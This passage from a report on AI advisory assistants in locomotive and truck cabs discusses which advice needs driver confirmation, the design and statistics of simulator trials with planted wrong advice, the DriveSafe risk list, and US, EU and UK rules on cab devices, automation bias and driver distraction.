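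| Advisories | Number | Time spent checking | Expected delay avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | 950 | 4,750 s | 570 s |
| Hard to reverse | 50 | 250 s | 900 s |
| All | 1,000 | 5,000 s | 1,470 s |

Checking every advisory takes more than three times as much time as it saves. If the operator checks only the 50, the time saved is more than three times the time spent. The operator then also sees only one prompt for every 20 advisories, so answering it is less likely to become a habit like cancelling the AWS horn.

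Engineers should decide in advance which actions belong on the list, because a model that misdiagnoses the fault may also be wrong about the consequences. The list must account for the train's position and speed. A driver can normally correct a decision to coast by applying power again, but cannot do so just before a neutral section. Advice to carry on can be as hard to reverse as advice to act if the train passes the last place where it could have stopped safely.

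A "yes" button would still only authorise the actions on the list. The assistant could instead ask the driver to enter the failed converter's number from the train's own display, without showing a number itself. In the example at the start, the driver would enter 1, the software would find that the advice was about converter 2, and the assistant would withdraw the advice.

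## How advisories are tested and regulated

To find out whether drivers would catch an advisory that names the wrong converter, researchers have to show one to some drivers and count how many do. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with a language model in a train or truck cab, and few of the rules that apply to cabs clearly require one.

### A trial with planted mistakes

A suitable trial would put trained operators in a full-sized simulator and divide them into three groups. The first would use only the usual displays and procedures. The second would also have a conventional advisory, such as a searchable fault dictionary, and the third would have an AI assistant in place of the conventional one. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the language model offers anything beyond a lookup table. Both aids should receive the same data from the train, unlike the two assistants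 at Telluride.

Suppose that each group has 30 train drivers and that every driver deals with the same 40 faults over several weeks. The two groups with an aid would receive this mixture of advice:

| Advice | Faults per driver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | The right procedure, in time to use it |
| Late | 2 | The right procedure, after the last moment when it would work |
| Missing | 2 | Nothing, although the train's display shows a fault |
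| Wrong | 2 | An instruction to isolate the converter that still works |

Half of the faults of each kind would occur on a quiet stretch, and half while a controller is calling and the train is approaching restrictive signals. The researchers should vary which faults come with wrong advice, or one unusually hard fault could distort the result.

Wrong advice has to be rare in the trial. If drivers got a wrong answer half the time, as the workers judging hotel reviews did, they would soon stop trusting the assistant, and the trial would not detect the complacency that develops when an assistant is usually right. The planted mistakes should also resemble those the model makes itself, such as recommending a procedure that suits most trains but not the one being driven.

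Each driver should stay in one group, because experience with an assistant can change how someone works without it. The planted mistakes should be used only in a simulator, since no railway could responsibly give wrong advice to the driver of a passenger train. A later trial in service could still measure how long drivers look at the screen.

### What to count

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
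| Hazards detected | Put trespassers and unexpected signals on the line, some of them while advice is on the screen |
| Response time | Start the clock when the fault or hazard appears, and report missed events separately |
| Glances | Record the longest look inside the cab as well as the total |
| Wrong advice followed | Divide the wrong advisories that drivers act on by all the wrong ones |
| Correct advice rejected | Do the same for correct advisories that drivers ignore or override |
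| Performance after withdrawal | Remove both aids for a final session and compare all three groups |

Hazard detection is the most direct measure of distraction, but measuring it requires many events. A trial needs about 200 hazards per group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a group that detects 80% of hazards from one that detects 90%. That is about seven hazards for each of the 30 drivers, and more if some drivers are consistently better than others.

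Response time should include the time the driver spends waiting for advice, so measurement should start before the advice arrives. The two measures of reliance should be considered together, because a driver who ignores the assistant completely gets a perfect score for resisting wrong advice.

The final session tests whether drivers have come to depend on the assistant. All three groups will have practised on the same faults by then, so if the AI group does worse than the group that never had an aid, its drivers probably learned less from the practice.

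### What ratings, accuracy scores and short trials miss

Developers often report whether people liked an assistant, which is easy to measure but is weak evidence of safety. Drivers hardly noticed the load of talking to Gemini Live, and the people choosing meal ingredients disliked the designs that protected them best. Satisfaction is still worth recording because it affects whether operators will use an aid at all, but a high score cannot offset missed hazards.

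A test of the model alone shows how often its answers are wrong, but not how often operators follow the wrong ones, what they miss while reading the correct ones, or whether the answers arrive in time.

Short trials have two weaknesses. If an assistant is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that ten advisories will all be correct, so an evaluation without planted mistakes will usually contain no wrong advice for the driver to resist. Drivers also need time to become complacent. In the earlier calculation, a driver had reason to stop checking only after 89 correct answers in a row, more than twice the number of faults in the proposed trial. Even several weeks may therefore be too short, so researchers should test some drivers again after a year of normal use.

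### What 60 clean results can prove

Suppose that researchers show wrong advice 60 times and no driver acts on it. This sounds like strong evidence that drivers are safe from bad advice. But if drivers follow a share p of wrong advisories, and each exposure is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no wrong action in 60 exposures is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

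Even if no driver takes a wrong action in the test, the true rate of wrong actions could be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of exposures gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. If one driver takes a wrong action, the limit rises to 7.7%.

| To rule out a rate above | Independent exposures needed, with no wrong action |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

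In the proposed trial, each of the AI group's 30 drivers receives two wrong advisories. These 60 exposures are not fully independent, because a driver who checks the first advisory carefully will probably check the second. If the correlation between a driver's two responses is 0.5, the 60 exposures are equivalent to about 40 independent ones, and the limit rises to 7.2%. Only 30 of the exposures happen under high workload, where the limit is 9.5%. Adding drivers is better than giving each driver more wrong advisories, which would also make drivers suspicious.

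A trial this size can still identify a bad assistant, although showing that an assistant is safe takes far more evidence. If drivers followed 60% of wrong advice, as in the earlier example, five independent exposures to wrong advice would have a 99% chance of producing at least one wrong action.

### DriveSafe as a source of test cases

Researchers also have to decide which failures to plant. Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026), in *DriveSafe*, list 129 risks of language-model assistants for drivers, grouped into technical, business, societal and ethical domains. Experts in autonomous driving and human–machine interaction reviewed the list. Many of its entries, such as misleading marketing, have little to do with a cab trial, but others convert easily into events:

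| Risk in DriveSafe | Possible event in a cab trial |
|---|---|
| Silent timeout | The assistant stops responding before a neutral section and shows no message |
| False certainty in edge cases | It gives a confident procedure for a fault that no manual covers |
| Partial context retrieval | It finds only half of the procedure and leaves out the last step |
| Information overload | It displays 80 words as the train approaches a signal |
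| No safe fallback | The data connection fails halfway through an answer |

Kumar and colleagues wrote one unsafe prompt for each risk and gave them to six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. They counted a response as correct if the model refused or redirected the driver to something safer. Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the model and domain. The percentages for the societal domain are all consistent with a set of seven prompts, so one answer may have changed a score by 14 points. Kumar and colleagues say they wanted only to check that the prompts were realistic and hard, not to rank the models.

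Refusal is the wrong test for most advice about faults, because a driver with a failed converter has a legitimate question and a model that refused every question would score 100%. The taxonomy includes false refusal as a risk, but testing with unsafe prompts can't detect it. No drivers took part, so DriveSafe is useful for deciding what to test but offers no evidence on how drivers would respond.

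### Devices in American locomotive cabs

US law already restricts train crews' use of electronic devices. Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Communications* (2011), a driver at the controls of a moving train may not use a railway-supplied device, even for work. Personal devices must be off and any earpiece removed from the ear. Other crew members may use a supplied device in the leading cab for an authorised purpose if the whole crew holds a safety briefing and agrees that it is safe. The main restrictions had the same wording in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations.

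A chatbot on a driver's tablet would therefore seem to be illegal while the train is moving, but the definition of "electronic device" excludes information displays in the cab, fixed or portable, that are necessary to operate a train. The text doesn't settle whether an assistant built into such a display is exempt. A supplier could argue that it is, and the regulator could answer that the assistant can't be necessary because trains ran without it for years.

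The Federal Railroad Administration's *FRA Federal Regulations Concerning the Use of Electronic Devices* summarises further exceptions, which apply only if the use does not interfere with anyone's safety-related duties. Crews may use a device to respond to an emergency or, if the railway's own rules allow it, to look up a stored rule, special instruction or other directive. A page from an approved fault procedure fits the second exception much better than an answer a model has just written, which gives American railways a legal reason to prefer a library of approved messages.

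Appendix E to the rules on signal and train control (eCFR) comes closer to requiring a trial, because designers must carry out "utility tests of decision aids" to establish clear benefits. They must also consider "reduced situational awareness and over-reliance" and avoid displays that distract operators from safety duties. Text must be short and simple, and operators must not have to remember more than three pieces of information at once.

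These requirements are sensible, but they give time saved and better decisions as the examples of a benefit. A supplier might therefore test only for speed and miss a loss of awareness like the one in the simulated formaldehyde plant. The appendix also covers only processor-based signal and train control products, which probably excludes an assistant that explains traction faults.

A similar appendix on safety-critical electronic controls for locomotives consists mostly of recommendations. As reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Recommended Practices for Design and Safety Analysis*, it recommends that suppliers analyse human factors, plan how to monitor the product after introduction, and record their assumptions about human performance in a form that railways can compare with experience. For example, if a supplier assumes that drivers will reject nine in ten wrong answers, the railway could check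 this against its records. Under the appendix, a railway, the supplier or the regulator may also decide that an independent review is necessary. An advisory that controls nothing could also fall outside the appendix's scope.

### Texting rules for truck drivers

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Limiting the Use of Wireless Communication Devices* (2010) banned commercial vehicle drivers from texting. According to CustomsMobile's *Prohibition against texting*, the current rule also forbids their employers from allowing or requiring it, and the ban applies while a truck is waiting at a light or in traffic. Drivers may text after pulling off the road and stopping somewhere safe.

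The Georgia Department of Driver Services explains in its manual for drivers that texting includes reading text from an electronic device as well as typing it. Reading an assistant's written answer on a phone would probably count. The rules exempt fleet-management systems and dispatching devices, but J. J. Keller, a compliance company, notes that the exemption covers only purposes the rules don't otherwise prohibit. Reading a chatbot's answers while driving is therefore not clearly legal, even on a dispatching screen.

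Drivers and their employers also face a ban on hand-held phones, set out in eCFR's *Using a hand-held mobile telephone*. A hands-free spoken assistant avoids both restrictions, which gives suppliers a reason to choose speech.

The United States also has no federal distraction guidelines for voice systems. NHTSA's glance limits cover built-in screens, and the agency planned to follow them with guidelines for portable devices and then for voice. It proposed the portable-device guidelines in 2016 but never completed them. Kumar and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Volkswagen and General Motors are all adding language models to cars or working on it. Without federal guidelines for voice, each manufacturer decides how to test cognitive load and whether to test it at all.

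### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and remain aware of this bias, particularly when the systems give recommendations.

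Awareness alone is a weak remedy, as the pilots with the false engine fire showed. A supplier could meet the wording with a training slide, although the Act's separate accuracy and risk-management requirements go further.

A cab advisory counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover and require an outside body to assess. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Advice on when to coast would usually not meet this definition, but advice on whether to isolate a converter might, depending on what harm a wrong answer could cause.

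Even then, Article 14 does not apply directly to most cabs. For trains, road vehicles and aircraft, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the laws that already govern those products, and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A train supplier would therefore face these requirements only if new railway rules adopt them. In control rooms, Article 14 could apply directly to a power-grid assistant, because the Act separately lists AI safety components used to manage road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

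The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the separately listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

### Distraction warnings in new vehicles

EU law already addresses distraction on the road, one of the two harms this report covers. The General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars, vans, buses and trucks to have an advanced driver distraction warning, which monitors where the driver is looking and alerts them when they look away for too long. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2024 and to every new vehicle since July 2026.

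The technical rules mainly address drivers who look down. The system must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 90 km/h, a car covers about 88 metres in 3.5 seconds. A driver who read the 40-word advisory in two-second glances would look away from the road for a total of 12 seconds or more without setting off the warning, because no single glance would be long enough. The system is useful for catching the most dangerous glances, but it does not make long messages safe. It also can't detect when a driver watching the road is absorbed in a conversation.

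These systems will not provide much data for research either, because the law lets them keep only the data they need to function and forbids sharing it with third parties. The requirement does not cover trains or aircraft, and in the American tests described earlier, cameras were not ready for use in real train cabs.

### Aviation and railway regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed guidance on AI assistance. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts systems by how much they take over from people. Level 1A systems help a person gather and interpret information, and level 1B systems support a decision, for example by ranking airports for a diversion. Level 2 systems can also decide and act while a person directs or supervises them.

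EASA asks for more evidence as a system's AI level and potential harm rise. It also asks developers to decide when an explanation should appear, given how urgent the situation is and what the user needs. This is consistent with the argument for giving a pilot the action first and the reason later.

The guidance is harder to apply to a language model than to a narrower system. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. For software that recognises runways, they can list types of runway, weather and light, but a chatbot accepts any question. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal guidance based on the same approach, but developers do not yet have a settled process for getting approval.

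Britain has chosen to apply existing railway law to AI. The Office of Rail and Road writes in its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan* (2026) that its role is "not to regulate AI itself" but to make sure that AI used for regulated activities can be governed and audited. Railway companies must manage digital risks within their safety management systems, as they do other risks.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail and road* (2026) announced a plan with six actions. The most relevant are a Digital Safety Strategy, due by the end of September; updated guidance on how safety law applies to AI, due by the end of 2026; and a report on methods such as regulatory sandboxes (supervised, time-limited trials), due by March 2027. The regulator does not appear to have published the strategy by early December.

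Applying existing law avoids a gap while new rules are written, and it covers an assistant whatever technology it uses. But the plan doesn't mention driver advisories, and the projects it names for learning about AI concern maintaining infrastructure, writing timetables and running the network. The regulator's review of the law also found that few people in the industry knew about the existing guidance. A company that wants to put a language model in a cab still has to work out for itself how much evidence is enough.

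### Whether a human in charge justifies less proof

Suppliers can argue that an advisory needs less proof than automatic control, because wrong advice has no effect until someone acts on it. Even if a driver does, train protection will still stop the train at most red signals. Demanding the same evidence as for a braking system could also keep useful help out of cabs, leaving drivers to search a manual or wait for a mechanic. EASA's levels partly reflect this view.

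The objection is that operators are only assumed to be able to catch mistakes, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that they can. If operators follow 60% of wrong advice, having a person in charge reduces errors by a factor of only 1.7, compared with the factor of ten that HSE lets a plant claim for an operator's response to an alarm.

Both sides have a point, and the amount of proof required should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Coasting advice needs little proof because its mistakes do little harm. For advice on isolating equipment or continuing with a fault, a supplier that counts on the operator as a safeguard should have to demonstrate that the safeguard works. To claim at 95% confidence that operators reduce the risk tenfold, the supplier would have to show that they follow fewer than 10% of wrong advisories. In a trial with 60 independent exposures to wrong advisories,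 operators could follow no more than one.
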